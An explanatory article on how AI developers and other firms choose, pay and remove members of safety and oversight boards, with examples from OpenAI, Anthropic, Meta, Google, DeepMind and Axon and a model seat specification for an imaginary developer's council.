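# How AI Developers Choose the Members of Their Safety and Oversight Boards

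## Oversight bodies at AI developers and who fills their seats

An oversight body at an AI developer is a committee, trust, board or council whose job is to check the company's decisions about safety or ethics. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has a Safety and Security Committee (SSC) that can stop a model's release. At Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, the trustees of a Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) elect most of the company's directors. Meta's Oversight Board decides disputes over posts on Facebook and Instagram. Google closed its outside council on AI ethics in 2019, one week after announcing it.

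These bodies differ widely in their legal powers and in how their members are chosen. The selection process matters because a committee with the right to halt a product provides little oversight if the person in charge of that product picks its members and can remove them. Understanding how members are chosen requires some knowledge of company law.

### How a company is run

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, the board appoints the chief executive and other senior executives, and the executives run the business day to day. Delaware law governs both Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* places a corporation's business under the direction of its board, unless the company's founding document, the certificate of incorporation, provides otherwise. So shareholders who object to the release of a model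 can vote for other directors, but they cannot order the board to hold the model back. Directors normally stand for election every year, as a Delaware court noted in *Roven v. Cotter*, though a company may have a "classified" board, whose members serve longer, staggered terms.

Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, describe how venture capital firms that invest in young companies insist on their own board seats to limit the risk of their investment.

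A board can delegate almost all of its authority to committees of directors, according to Open Casebook's *DGCL Sec. 141*, a teaching guide to that section of Delaware corporate law. One common example is the nominating committee, which proposes candidates for the board. Stock exchange rules usually call for independent directors on this committee, but Nasdaq exempts a "controlled company", a listed company in which one holder has most of the votes for directors. Anthropic is using that exemption to put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee, The Standard reported in *Who controls powerful AI?* in October 2026. Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee, which then had two members, Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell. The forum writer loops (2026) says in *Anthropic's corporate structure* that both men held board seats that the trust fills, so the trustees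 had to choose them as directors before they could join the committee.

Directors owe duties of loyalty and care to the corporation and its stockholders, as the State of Delaware explains in *The Delaware Way*. These duties are looser in a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial company are both PBCs. PBC status does not determine who elects the directors.

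### A nonprofit or a trust above the company

A nonprofit or a trust, rather than investors seeking a return, can hold a company's voting shares. The nonprofit's directors or the trust's trustees then choose the company's board.

OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, the OpenAI Foundation. When the two organisations took their present form in October 2025, the Foundation owned 26% of the commercial company, OpenAI Group, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Despite this minority stake, the Foundation has special voting rights that let it appoint every director of OpenAI Group and replace them at any time. A nonprofit has no shareholders, so its directors generally pick their own successors. Outside supervision comes from the state. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI lists conditions on which the state agreed not to oppose the restructuring.

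A parent organization adds little oversight if the same people sit on both boards. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group critical of the restructuring, raised this objection in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025). The boards of the OpenAI Foundation and the company had the same members except for Zico Kolter, who chairs the SSC. The group argued that if those shared members turned out to be loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's power to hire and fire would mean almost nothing. In September 2026 the Foundation added the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano to its board and made him, like Kolter, a non-voting observer on the company's board, who can attend its meetings and see its papers.

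Anthropic placed a trust, the Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), above its board. In a trust, trustees hold property for a purpose or for someone else's benefit. The LTBT holds Class T stock, which pays nothing but carries the right to elect and remove certain directors. These directors make up a majority of the board, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing. Anthropic intends the trustees to be financially disinterested, meaning that they own no equity or profit share in the company. The trust fills four board seats, and Anthropic's seven co-founders control the other three because they hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters.

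Choosing the directors does not mean making their decisions. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, could not tell from the prospectus who would have the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a law and AI programme at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he did not think he had seen any explicit mandate to defer to the board.

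### Advice and binding decisions

A company is free to ignore an advisory body's views but has a legal duty to comply with a binding decision. Schuett, Reuel and Carlier (2023) caution in *How to design an AI ethics board* that even a binding decision cannot physically stop anyone. If a company signs a contract to obey an outside board and then disobeys, the worst legal result is whatever it owes for breach of contract. They knew of one ethics board with binding authority, Meta's Oversight Board, whose authority covered content moderation rather than the release of AI systems.

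OpenAI now has both kinds of body. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses risks and recommends safeguards, and the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The SSC sits above them and can require changes or a complete halt, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Not For Private Gain (2026) reports that Kolter testified in court that the committee had formally asked for a delay twice. It also found no public evidence that the committee's part-time members have their own staff.

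Members of an advisory body can put pressure on a company over a decision by going public or resigning. But they can resign only once, and doing so removes the people who were willing to object. Axon, which makes Taser stun guns, had an eleven-member ethics board. In 2022 the company announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting the board, and nine members resigned. Later that year, Axon named a new council to give feedback on a limited number of products.

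### Appointing, removing and calling to account

Appointing power is the legal or practical ability to decide who takes a seat, and removal power is the ability to end a member's service against the member's wishes. Different parties can hold these powers. At OpenAI Group, only the Foundation can appoint directors, but shareholders can also remove up to a third of the board in any twelve months by a two-thirds vote. Not For Private Gain objected that shareholders could use this power to remove directors they thought too devoted to the mission.

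The definition includes the word "practical" because of what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. The board used its legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Fan and Nguyen recount that within three days nearly 670 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board reinstated him and resigned. The signatories also asked for two new independent directors and suggested Bret Taylor and Will Hurd. Two days later Altman was back and Taylor chaired a new board, with Adam D'Angelo the only member remaining from the old one. The employees had no vote on the board's membership, but together with investors, who were also applying pressure, they decided most of the seats.

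An independent director has none of the employment, family or business ties to the company that a stated rule forbids, though some rules are stricter than others. People often confuse independence with accountability, which is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can impose a consequence. A hypothetical case shows why the two should be kept separate.

Suppose a developer, Harrow AI, has a safety council that must approve every new model, and a retired judge joins it for life. She has never worked for Harrow, owns no shares in it and has no relatives there, so she passes any normal test of independence. After a year she stops reading the test results and approves four models in a row from the summaries. People may complain, but nobody can make her explain herself or replace her. If she instead had a one-year term that Harrow's chief executive could renew or not, she would be just as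 independent on paper, but she would be accountable to the person she is there to check. If she blocked a model he wanted to release in November, he would decide in December whether she stayed.

Harrow could do better by letting a court or an outside trustee remove her only for neglecting the work. Schuett and colleagues recommend something close to this. They say removal should require a special majority and a special reason, such as a breach of the board's code of conduct, and that a member should never lose a seat over the substance of a decision.

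### Six ways to fill a seat

The table sorts the methods by who holds each power. The entries for Meta follow Schuett and colleagues and give the position in 2023.

| Method | Who nominates | Who decides | Who can remove | Real body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company executives | Executives | Executives | Executives, who can also close the whole body | Google's 2019 advisory council |
| Sitting directors | Directors, often through a nominating committee | The full board | The same board | OpenAI's SSC |
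| Self-renewing trust | Sitting trustees | The trustees, by vote | The trustees, when a one-year term runs out | Anthropic's LTBT |
| Founders and investors | Founders, or investors with a right to a seat | Whoever holds most of the relevant votes | Usually the same holders | The three Anthropic board seats outside the trust's control |
| Outside nomination | The public, sitting members and the company's directors | A committee of the body selects; trustees appoint | The body's membership committee recommends removal | Meta's Oversight Board |
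| Government rules | The developer | The developer's directors, within limits the state has set | The developer's directors, within the same limits | The chair of OpenAI's SSC, who may not sit on the commercial company's board |

Most real bodies mix these methods. OpenAI's directors choose the members of its Safety and Security Committee, but an agreement with California narrows their choice of chair. Where sitting members choose their own successors, someone else has to choose the first members, and Anthropic's founders helped select its first trustees. Frazier told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve the company's mission or could raise doubts about the trustees' independence. It may do both, since people the founders trusted will tend to look for successors they trust themselves.

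Nomination has its own column because whoever draws up the list of candidates can decide the outcome before anyone votes. An open call for names, as at Meta's Oversight Board, widens the list but gives the public no say in who is chosen from it.

### An early framework for designing a board

Schuett and Carlier worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and Reuel at Stanford University. They published their paper in April 2023, before most of today's bodies existed. For example, the nonprofit's board set out the SSC's authority in September 2024, and OpenAI's present structure dates from October 2025. They mainly had in mind an "ethics board" alongside the company's board of directors, and they listed five questions for anyone setting one up.

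- What is the board responsible for? It might advise the directors, review releases, help to assess risks, examine how the company manages risk, interpret its ethics principles or hear from whistleblowers.
- What is its legal structure? A separate entity under contract is freer to object. A committee of employees finds things out more easily, but management can disband it.
- Who sits on it?
- How does it decide, and do its decisions bind the company? Details count here. A board that can meet only when the company asks is no use in an emergency.
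- What resources does it have? Meta's board had a budget of $20 million a year, and Meta paid for several years in advance through a trust, which makes it harder to use money as leverage.

Schuett and colleagues treat a board's first appointments separately from later ones. A company's directors can choose the first members themselves, as Axon's did, or set up a formation committee, as Meta did. They lean towards a committee, because choosing members takes time and expertise and an early mistake can make the whole board fail. At Google, for example, two of the council's eight members were controversial enough to prompt staff petitions. For later vacancies, Schuett and colleagues think a board is more independent if it appoints its own new members, since otherwise the company can shift the board's direction over time.

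The paper's other advice is mostly about trade-offs. A large board can handle more cases but is harder to fill because qualified people are scarce. On a small board, a single conflict of interest matters more. Management is more likely to listen to senior members, which matters most for a board that can only advise. Members' time is also limited. Axon's board had two official meetings a year, and members received $5,000 annually plus $5,000 for each meeting they attended. According to the paper, it is doubtful that a part-time board can properly review a company's risk management.

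The paper's advice rests on argument and a handful of cases. It has no measurements of whether some board designs reduced risk more than others, and its comparison in support of a formation committee is weak, since a committee at Google might have picked the same two people. The advice is also in tension with itself, because a board that appoints its own successors, and whose members cannot lose their seats over their decisions, is somewhat closer to the judge with a seat for life. The paper acknowledges this problem but does not resolve it, suggesting that a central organisation might one day oversee the ethics boards of several companies. It also suggests, as a topic for further research, that a company could let its ethics board appoint one or more of the company's directors. Anthropic's trust can now appoint four of the company's seven directors.

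## Setting the requirements for a seat

A nominating committee should write the eligibility rules before it considers candidates. Otherwise, it tends to write rules that fit the people it already likes. If the chief executive has suggested a friend who advises the company, nobody on the committee will be keen to propose a ban on paid advisers. The rules have to settle which ties disqualify a candidate, what members may earn and own, how long they serve, who can remove them and what they need to know.

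### What the Nasdaq test covers

The usual starting point is a stock exchange's definition of an independent director. Under Nasdaq's rule, people with certain ties to the company cannot count as independent. For everyone else, the company's board decides whether a relationship would interfere with the director's independent judgment.

Securities Lawyer 101's *When is a NYSE and NASDAQ Director independent?* lists the main disqualifications. A director is not independent if the company employs them, if they are a partner in its outside auditor, or if they or a family member received more than $120,000 from it in any twelve months of the past three years, with some exceptions. The limit used to be $100,000. Nasdaq asked to raise it in June 2008, and the SEC (2008), the US securities regulator, received no comments on the change.

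Because the limit applies to each twelve-month period, a consultant can pass after earning more in total than one who fails. A consultant who earns $10,000 a month from the company for three years collects $360,000 and passes, because he never receives more than $120,000 in any twelve months. A consultant who earned $125,000 for a single project two years ago fails. The board could still decide that the first consultant is too close to the company, but the board may itself want him as a member.

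Other ties are not on the list. Suppose Harrow AI, the imaginary developer from the previous section, wants a computer science professor for its safety council. She shared a flat with Harrow's chief executive when they were students, and their families go on holiday together. She agrees with him that the world will be safest if Harrow builds advanced AI before its rivals do. Harrow funds two of her doctoral students through her university, and last year the chief executive gave $2 million of his own money to a charity on whose board she sits. She would also like to run Harrow's research department one day.

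None of Nasdaq's specific rules disqualifies her. The research money goes to a university where she is not an executive, the donation was personal, and none of the rules covers friendship, shared ideology or ambition. The New York Stock Exchange does name charitable and consulting relationships among those that may matter, but the company's board decides whether a particular tie is serious enough to count.

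### Stricter rules on investments and jobs

Stock exchange rules on independence exist mainly to protect shareholders from managers, so a director can own many of the company's shares and still count as independent. On a safety body, a large holding is a conflict of interest, because a member with $3 million of the company's stock may lose money by voting to delay a model by six months. A ban on equity, like the one Anthropic intends for its trustees, removes this financial reason to approve a release.

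But banning members from owning the company's shares doesn't prevent every financial conflict. Fan and Nguyen describe how the same venture capital firms and large technology companies invest across a small group of AI startups. A member with no Harrow shares could own part of a fund that has invested in Harrow, or shares in the company that rents computers to Harrow. A stake in a rival is also a conflict, because the member might gain from a delay at Harrow. The rule should therefore cover stakes in competitors, major suppliers and large investors. It also needs an exception for broad index funds, or it will exclude almost anyone with a pension.

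Disclosure is the practical way to handle ties that a committee cannot sensibly ban. A rule against agreeing with the chief executive would be unworkable, but a candidate can list her grants, her friendships with executives and the charities she helps to run. Fan and Nguyen note a similar requirement in US securities rules, under which a listed company must disclose when a member of its audit, nominating or compensation committee is not independent. Disclosure does little if the only reader is a committee that has already made up its mind, so the company should publish at least a summary. Members should also update their statements every year.

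Recusal means stepping out of a decision because of a conflict of interest. It suits narrow conflicts, such as when a member's husband works for a firm that tests Harrow's models. She can leave the room when the council discusses that firm's contract. Recusal is a poor remedy for a member who owns Harrow shares, because she would have a conflict over every release.

Recusals can also leave too few people to decide. If a five-member council needs four members for a quorum (the minimum for a valid vote) and two recuse themselves, it cannot act. Schuett and colleagues warn that too high a quorum biases a board towards inaction. At a company that may release a model unless the council objects, inaction means the release goes ahead.

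A cooling-off period requires a set time between working for a company and overseeing it. Nasdaq's three-year look-back imposes one before service begins. A period after service is at least as important, because a member who hopes for a job at the company has a reason to be agreeable while serving. Such a rule would delay moves like Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar's from Anthropic's trust to Anthropic itself. A two-year ban on working for a major employer in one's field is a serious sacrifice for someone in mid-career but trivial for a 70-year-old, so a long ban will shift the membership towards retired people.

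### How pay can create dependence

A member with no shares can still depend on the company for money. Nasdaq's $120,000 limit does not count fees for serving on the board, so a director can earn more than that from board work every year and still count as independent under the rule. Schuett and colleagues mention reports that members of Meta's Oversight Board receive six-figure salaries.

The effect of a fee depends on who receives it. A retired bank executive might hardly notice $150,000 a year, but the same sum could double a university lecturer's income, and she might then take on a bigger mortgage. If Harrow's chief executive decides whether to renew her appointment, she could lose half her income by blocking his model.

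Unpaid service removes this dependence, but it limits membership to people who can afford it, and they will have less time for the work. Schuett and colleagues think unpaid service is reasonable only for part-time or light-touch boards.

A better remedy is to take the fee out of the company's control once the member has started. The company can set one amount for the whole term, the same for every member, and give the money to an outside trustee in advance. It should also rule out bonuses and paid consulting. If the company later abolishes the body, its members should still receive the rest of their fees. Otherwise, the company could threaten their income by threatening to abolish the body.

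### Terms and removal at the Federal Reserve

Long, secure terms can similarly protect members from pressure. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024), an essay on the legal site Lawfare, proposed borrowing protections from US agencies such as the Federal Reserve, the country's central bank. The president appoints the seven governors who run it to 14-year terms, with the Senate's approval, and can remove them early only "for cause", meaning for a sufficient reason. The bank funds itself with interest from government securities it owns, so Congress cannot use an annual budget to pressure it.

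The seven seats have staggered 14-year terms, with one ending every two years. A president therefore normally fills only two seats in a four-year term, unless governors leave early.

Caputo compared this with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as it stood in October 2024. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the rules did not protect members from removal. The board relied on the group for information about the risks of new models. Caputo suggested that the board ratify appointments, that members be protected from removal, and that OpenAI give the group dedicated funding that did not depend on the company's growth. He accepted that these changes would add friction and use resources.

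An oversight body can stagger its members' terms without making them last 14 years. OpenAI has existed only since 2015, and technical knowledge of AI goes out of date quickly, which favors shorter terms. On a five-member council with five-year terms, one ending each year, anyone who wants a new majority must wait for three vacancies, which takes at least two years. If all five members had one-year terms, the same person could replace the whole council within a year.

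Renewal weakens the protection of a fixed term, as with the Harrow judge's one-year term, and a single longer term avoids this problem. Members of Meta's Oversight Board serve for three years and can renew twice, according to Schuett and colleagues, although the board's own membership committee recommends renewals.

### What counts as cause

A promise to remove members only for cause gives them little protection if nobody has agreed what counts as cause. In August 2025, President Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, over allegations of mortgage fraud, which she denies. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to let her stay in office while her lawsuit continues.

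The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), a briefing for Congress, describes the dispute over what counts as cause for removing a governor. The government argued that cause included any concern the president might have about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence. Cook argued that it meant inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility. The court found the government's definition too lenient and Cook's too strict. It left the exact meaning open but said that the seriousness of the alleged misconduct and its connection to the governor's duties both matter.

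The Supreme Court's reasoning applies equally to a safety council. If any alleged misstep, past or present, could be a pretext for removal, a governor would have that in mind when voting. The court also held that Cook was entitled to a fair procedure before a final decision, with some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so.

In October 2026 Trump formed a committee to hear the case against Lisa Cook. Ballard Spahr's *Trump Committee To Hold Hearing On Possible Removal Of Lisa D. Cook* (2026) lists its three members as Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett and the heads of two federal agencies. The committee scheduled a closed hearing for 14 December and is to recommend whether there is cause to remove her. CBS News' *Fed's Lisa Cook won't participate in White House hearing without changes* reports that Cook's lawyer questioned the panel's impartiality and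 said she had no legal obligation to attend.

A company could easily copy this weakness. Harrow might promise to remove council members only for serious misconduct but let its chief executive choose the panel that decides what counts as serious. Its rules should list the acceptable causes for removal, specify whether they include conduct before the appointment, and give the decision to someone management doesn't control.

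### Where the comparison fails

The Federal Reserve's protection against firing without cause is now an exception even within government. On the day it ruled for Cook, the Supreme Court also upheld Trump's firing of a member of the Federal Trade Commission and struck down the requirement to show cause. The Associated Press' *Supreme Court says Fed’s Cook can keep her job for now* (2026) reports that the reasoning extends to other agencies, including those for labour relations and consumer products. Caputo had named the Federal Trade Commission alongside the Federal Reserve as a model. The ruling rests on the constitutional separation of powers, which does not bind private companies, so a developer can still promise its overseers more protection than Congress can now give most regulators.

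A company's promise to protect council members from removal is easier to undo than the law that protects the Fed's governors. Only Congress can change that law, but a company and its shareholders can often amend the document that protects a council. Under Delaware law, a majority of shareholders can remove ordinary directors with or without cause, but they can normally remove directors with staggered terms on a classified board only for cause. This rule does not protect a director's place on a safety committee, because the full board usually decides who sits on its committees.

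The remedies differ as well. Cook has kept her seat while she sues. Someone dismissed from a company's outside council in breach of contract can usually expect money at best.

A company can also abolish the whole body or let it expire. President Andrew Jackson ended the national role of the Second Bank of the United States this way. He could not control the bank through appointments, because private stockholders chose 20 of its 25 directors, so in 1832 he vetoed a bill to extend its charter. Harrow could likewise end a troublesome council by not renewing its contract or its budget, however well the rules protected each member.

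Caputo points out that a president is at least supposed to serve the public, whereas a developer's executives also have profits to pursue. This difference strengthens the case for protection. But governors need the Senate's approval, and a private council may have no such outside check. If nobody outside the council can remove a member for neglect, strong job protection would let a retired judge who stops reading the test results keep the seat.

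### Specialists, generalists and a small pool of candidates

These rules shrink an already small pool of candidates. Few people understand frontier models, the most capable AI systems, well enough to see what is missing from a test report. Most of them learned by working for a developer, advising it or doing research it funded. Schuett and colleagues expect full-time seats to be much harder to fill than part-time ones.

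Strict rules can also exclude people who have shown that they will object. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which worked on keeping very advanced AI under control. Both resigned in May 2024. According to Fan and Nguyen, safety experts were leaving at that time because they thought the company had repeatedly failed to address their concerns. A three-year ban on former employees would keep both men off an OpenAI oversight body until May 2027. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021, so the same ban would not have kept him from joining the Foundation's board in 2026.

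Fan and Nguyen want state law to require every AI startup's board to have an AI safety committee of three independent directors, all of them AI safety experts from universities, AI labs or the private sector. The best argument for specialists is that an oversight body gets much of its information from the company it oversees. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold facts, overemphasise the convenient ones or bury the important ones in long documents. Suppose a company reports that its new model could not help testers plan a cyberattack. A non-specialist might accept the result, but a specialist would ask which tools the testers gave the model, how many attempts they made and whether they had stopped it from refusing such requests.

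The proposal has weak points. An expert from a rival lab may count as independent under an exchange rule and still have an interest in slowing the company down. Fan and Nguyen also suggest that the National Venture Capital Association could publish a list of willing candidates on its website, but companies would then choose their safety overseers from a list kept by a trade body for investors. Their comparison of the safety committee with a company's audit committee points towards a mixed committee, because they describe an audit committee as having at least one financial expert, not as consisting entirely of accountants.

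Generalists bring skills that AI researchers often lack. A lawyer can work out whether the council has a right to see a document that management is withholding. People from security work are used to planning for opponents who lie and adapt. A former regulator has probably had to refuse a powerful company, and knows what sort of evidence will hold up when the company challenges a decision. It is also easier to find generalists without ties to a developer, because they have worked in other fields. Anthropic's safety and risk committee was weighted toward generalists when its members were Narasimhan, a pharmaceutical executive, and Liddell, a former White House official.

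Generalists can buy some of the technical knowledge they lack. Schuett and colleagues suggest using specialist firms, auditors and partnerships with universities. But the consultants come from the same small pool as the expert candidates, and the company may already be using them. Generalists also need to know enough to ask useful questions and notice poor answers.

Mixed membership is a reasonable solution if the committee writes different rules for different seats. It can apply the strictest rules on past ties for lawyers, security experts and administrators, because it has plenty of candidates for those seats. For the technical seats, it can accept an older job or a modest research grant, as long as the candidate discloses it. The council should have at least two technical members, with ties to different companies, so that it still has technical expertise when one has to recuse herself.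 Two specialists can also disagree in front of the generalists, which makes it harder for them to defer to whoever sounds most certain.

### A model seat specification

The specification below is for one of two technical seats on a five-member safety council at Harrow. The other three members are a lawyer, a security expert and a former public official. The numbers are judgement calls that aren't based on any study, and a real committee should adjust them to its own pool of candidates. If nobody qualifies, the committee should relax a rule for everyone and advertise the seat again rather than waive the rule for one favourite.

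| Subject | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Work | The member reads the full test results before each major release and votes on whether it may go ahead. The work takes 15 to 20 hours a week. |
| Knowledge | The candidate has designed or run safety tests on large AI models and can explain to non-specialists what a test might miss. |
| Past ties | In the past three years the candidate has not worked or consulted for Harrow. Research grants from Harrow in that time paid for less than a tenth of the candidate's research. |
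| Family and friends | No close relative works for Harrow. The candidate has no close friendship with a senior executive. |
| Investments | The member owns no stake in Harrow, its competitors, its main suppliers or its large investors. Broad index funds are allowed. |
| Disclosure | Before nomination and every year afterwards, the member lists income, investments, grants, gifts, charity roles, relevant friendships and any talks about future jobs. Harrow publishes a summary. |
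| Recusal | The member steps out of any decision that affects a former employer, a funder or a relative. If the member disagrees, the other four decide. The minutes record the reason. |
| Pay | All members receive the same fixed fee. Harrow deposits the whole amount with an outside trustee before the term starts and pays members nothing else. |
| Term | The member serves one five-year term with no renewal. One of the council's five terms ends each year. |
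| Removal | The only causes are repeated neglect of the work, a hidden conflict of interest, a serious breach of confidentiality and inability to serve. A vote on a model is never a cause. |
| Removal procedure | The member receives the evidence in writing and has 21 days to answer. Removal needs the votes of three of the other four members and the agreement of an outside arbitrator whom Harrow's management did not choose. The member stays in the seat until then. |
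| After service | For two years the member accepts no job, contract or grant from Harrow. |

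## Selection by company executives

A seat specification like Harrow's does little good if the chief executive can waive it. Executives who choose an oversight body's members normally write its rules too.

The process is mostly private. An executive, or a few staff acting on the executive's behalf, lists candidates and approaches them one at a time. Those who agree may have to sign a confidentiality agreement. The company writes a charter setting out the body's job and powers, and then usually announces the members. Shareholders, employees and the public get no vote.

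Executives can also change the charter later. Suppose Harrow's chief executive sets up a council that "must approve" each new model, and in its second year the council blocks one. He could keep every member but amend the charter to say that the council "may comment on" new models. If his own office issued the charter, he might not need anyone's consent.

### Why companies do it this way

Selection by company executives is quick. Axon announced the eight founding members of its AI ethics board on 26 April 2018, and they held their first meeting the same day (Axon, 2018).

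Executives are probably also more willing to show unfinished work to people they picked themselves. In the *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019), the board members wrote that they had put detailed questions to Axon's engineers and that the company had always provided the information they asked for. They saw products still in development, under limited non-disclosure agreements that left them free to discuss a product once it was public. One member acted as an ombudsperson whom employees could approach with ethical concerns. The chief executive, Rick Smith, regularly came to meetings. Axon's presentations of its plans initially left the members little time for discussion, until the company began sending briefings and short videos in advance.

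A committee of employees has even better access, because its members already know the systems and whom to ask about them. Schuett and colleagues mentioned two such committees in 2023. Microsoft's AETHER Committee had 20 members, advised the company's leaders on AI and regularly invited engineers to its working groups. DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had an Institutional Review Committee that oversaw its human rights policy and played a key role in the release of AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins.

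Employees are badly placed to oppose the people they work for. An engineer who wants two more months of testing may have to tell the executive who decides on her promotion. Schuett and colleagues also think it very difficult, if not impossible, to make an internal board's decisions legally binding. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, whose members the chief executive was appointing in 2024, had a similar weakness. The safety committee that OpenAI's directors formed in May 2024 included the chief executive.

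Anyone judging an internal committee should look for a published rule on who appoints its members and who can remove them.

Executives may also choose members for the wrong reasons. Schuett and colleagues note that a company can use "celebrities" on its ethics board for public relations. A famous member may still do the job well, but an executive who wants publicity has little reason to check whether a candidate has time to read test results.

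### The unnamed board at DeepMind

Google bought DeepMind, a London company, in January 2014. Shead (2016) reported in Business Insider that DeepMind's founders would agree to the £400 million sale only if Google promised to look into the ethics of the technology it was buying. Google set up an ethics board at their request. The sale gave the founders leverage to obtain a safety body that Google might never have created by itself.

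The companies did not confirm the board's existence when they announced the sale. According to The Guardian, the public learned of it through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Senior people at DeepMind later acknowledged the board but refused to say who was on it, what it discussed or whether it had officially met.

Mustafa Suleyman, one of the company's founders, declined to explain how the board's members were chosen or what powers they would have, according to a press report reposted by the website Madan. He said the company would publish the information "in due course". When reporters asked about the secrecy, he said he completely agreed and had made the same point to Google's co-founder Larry Page, but that "fundamentally we remain a corporation".

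Another founder, Demis Hassabis, described the members as philosophers, lawyers and businesspeople in a 2016 profile quoted by the blogger pbokelly (2016). He expected to disclose their names "shortly" and was trying to set up an outside board that several companies would share. Three years later, *Google Announced An AI Advisory Council* (Shead, 2019) reported that the membership was still secret.

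The failure here was a lack of disclosure. The members may have been excellent, but outsiders could not check whether they owned Google shares or worked for Google, and could not know whom to contact with a concern. Suleyman's remarks suggest that the founders had won a promise to create a board but not the right to disclose its members' names. They had less bargaining power after the sale. Founders in the same position should have the sale contract specify how members will be appointed and when their names will be published.

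### Google's nine-day council

On 26 March 2019, Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council and named all the members. Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs and chief legal officer, introduced the council in *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (Walker, 2019). The council was to meet four times that year and publish a summary of its discussions.

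Its eight members were:

- Alessandro Acquisti, an economist who studied privacy
- Bubacarr Bah, a mathematician
- Joanna Bryson, a researcher in AI ethics
- William Burns, a former US diplomat
- De Kai, a researcher in language technology
- Luciano Floridi, a philosopher
- Dyan Gibbens, the chief executive of a drone company
- Kay Coles James, the president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank

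At a conference covered in MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), Walker said the council would have no power to veto projects but that its reports would "help keep us honest".

Critics immediately objected to Gibbens and James. Gibbens's company worked for the defence industry, and thousands of Google employees had already protested against supplying the US Air Force with AI to analyse drone footage. James's think tank had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people and opposed limits on carbon emissions. Acquisti withdrew on 30 March. By 1 April, 855 Google employees and 143 other people had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google's AI ethics council* (2019). Google closed the council on 4 April, before its members had met, according to The Star's *The Google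 AI ethics board with actual power is still around* (2019).

Bryson, a member of the council, thought Google had found exactly the people it wanted and had not vetted them carelessly. *What we lost when we lost Google ATEAC* (Bryson, 2019) lists the qualities that Google told her it had looked for. The company wanted people who knew things it didn't, came from varied backgrounds and would say exactly what they thought, but who could also listen and change their minds. The members would have spent a whole day at their first meeting looking for faults in a draft policy on face recognition.

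Google also wanted the council to win public trust. When Bryson asked about its right-leaning associations, the company answered that it needed diversity "to be convincing to society broadly", including Republicans, according to Tech.co's *Google Disbands AI Committee Before First Meeting*. The council therefore had two jobs that call for different people. A blunt outsider may be very good at finding faults in a policy, but winning public trust requires members whom most people will accept as fair judges. The letter's signatories wanted a third kind of member, representatives of vulnerable communities, at the centre of decisions.

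Google made the mistake of presenting a finished list without deciding what role the members would have or finding out how its staff would react. Once the names were public, Google would have angered conservatives by dropping James or prolonged the staff revolt by keeping her.

The members knew little about one another either. Bryson remembered an email that "finally revealed" the rest of the council, and she was too busy to look them up until just before they were due to meet. A company can reduce this risk by showing all candidates the full list before they accept and by confidentially asking a group of employees about the names. Some candidates would drop out at that stage, but privately, and the company could still choose someone else.

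### Axon's ethics board

Axon's board lasted four years and had some influence for much of that time. The company chose the founding members itself. Two of the eight ran law enforcement agencies, which are Axon's customers, and a third was president of the Police Foundation. The others included AI researchers, privacy specialists and Barry Friedman, a law professor. Axon had also invited people from civil liberties and racial justice groups, but most declined. Some were reluctant to sign the non-disclosure agreements, and critics published an open letter about the board's composition and working principles.

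Executives can privately invite their harshest critics, but those critics may not want to be associated with a body that the company controls. If they decline, the seats go to people who are more comfortable with the company.

Axon then gave up some control over who joined. The early members suggested new candidates and the existing board ratified them, which brought the membership to eleven by June 2019. Some members worried about the board perpetuating itself and began to discuss a more orderly way to nominate people. Three more members joined in 2020, increasing the representation of women and minorities, according to Biometric Update's *Axon increases AI Ethics Board diversity with three new members*.

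The company also asked the Policing Project, a non-profit centre at New York University, to provide staff for the board, and paid it $20,000 towards its expenses. Friedman directed the centre while sitting on the board. A committee should disclose this sort of tie, though it didn't stop Friedman from resigning in 2022.

The board had some successes. In 2019 Axon followed its advice and announced that it would not put face recognition in its body cameras. It also withdrew a tool for collecting data from social media after the members objected.

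According to the Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company's Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), Axon raised the idea of armed drones with the board more than a year before the resignations, as a device that police might use in place of a gun. The members voted 8–4 against even a limited trial. On 2 June 2022, soon after mass shootings in Buffalo and Uvalde, Axon announced a far more ambitious plan to station armed drones in schools and other public places and connect them to live surveillance cameras. Nine members resigned four days later. The Policing Project put the board's size at 13 by then, which suggests that the figure of 11 in Schuett and colleagues' paper dates from 2019.

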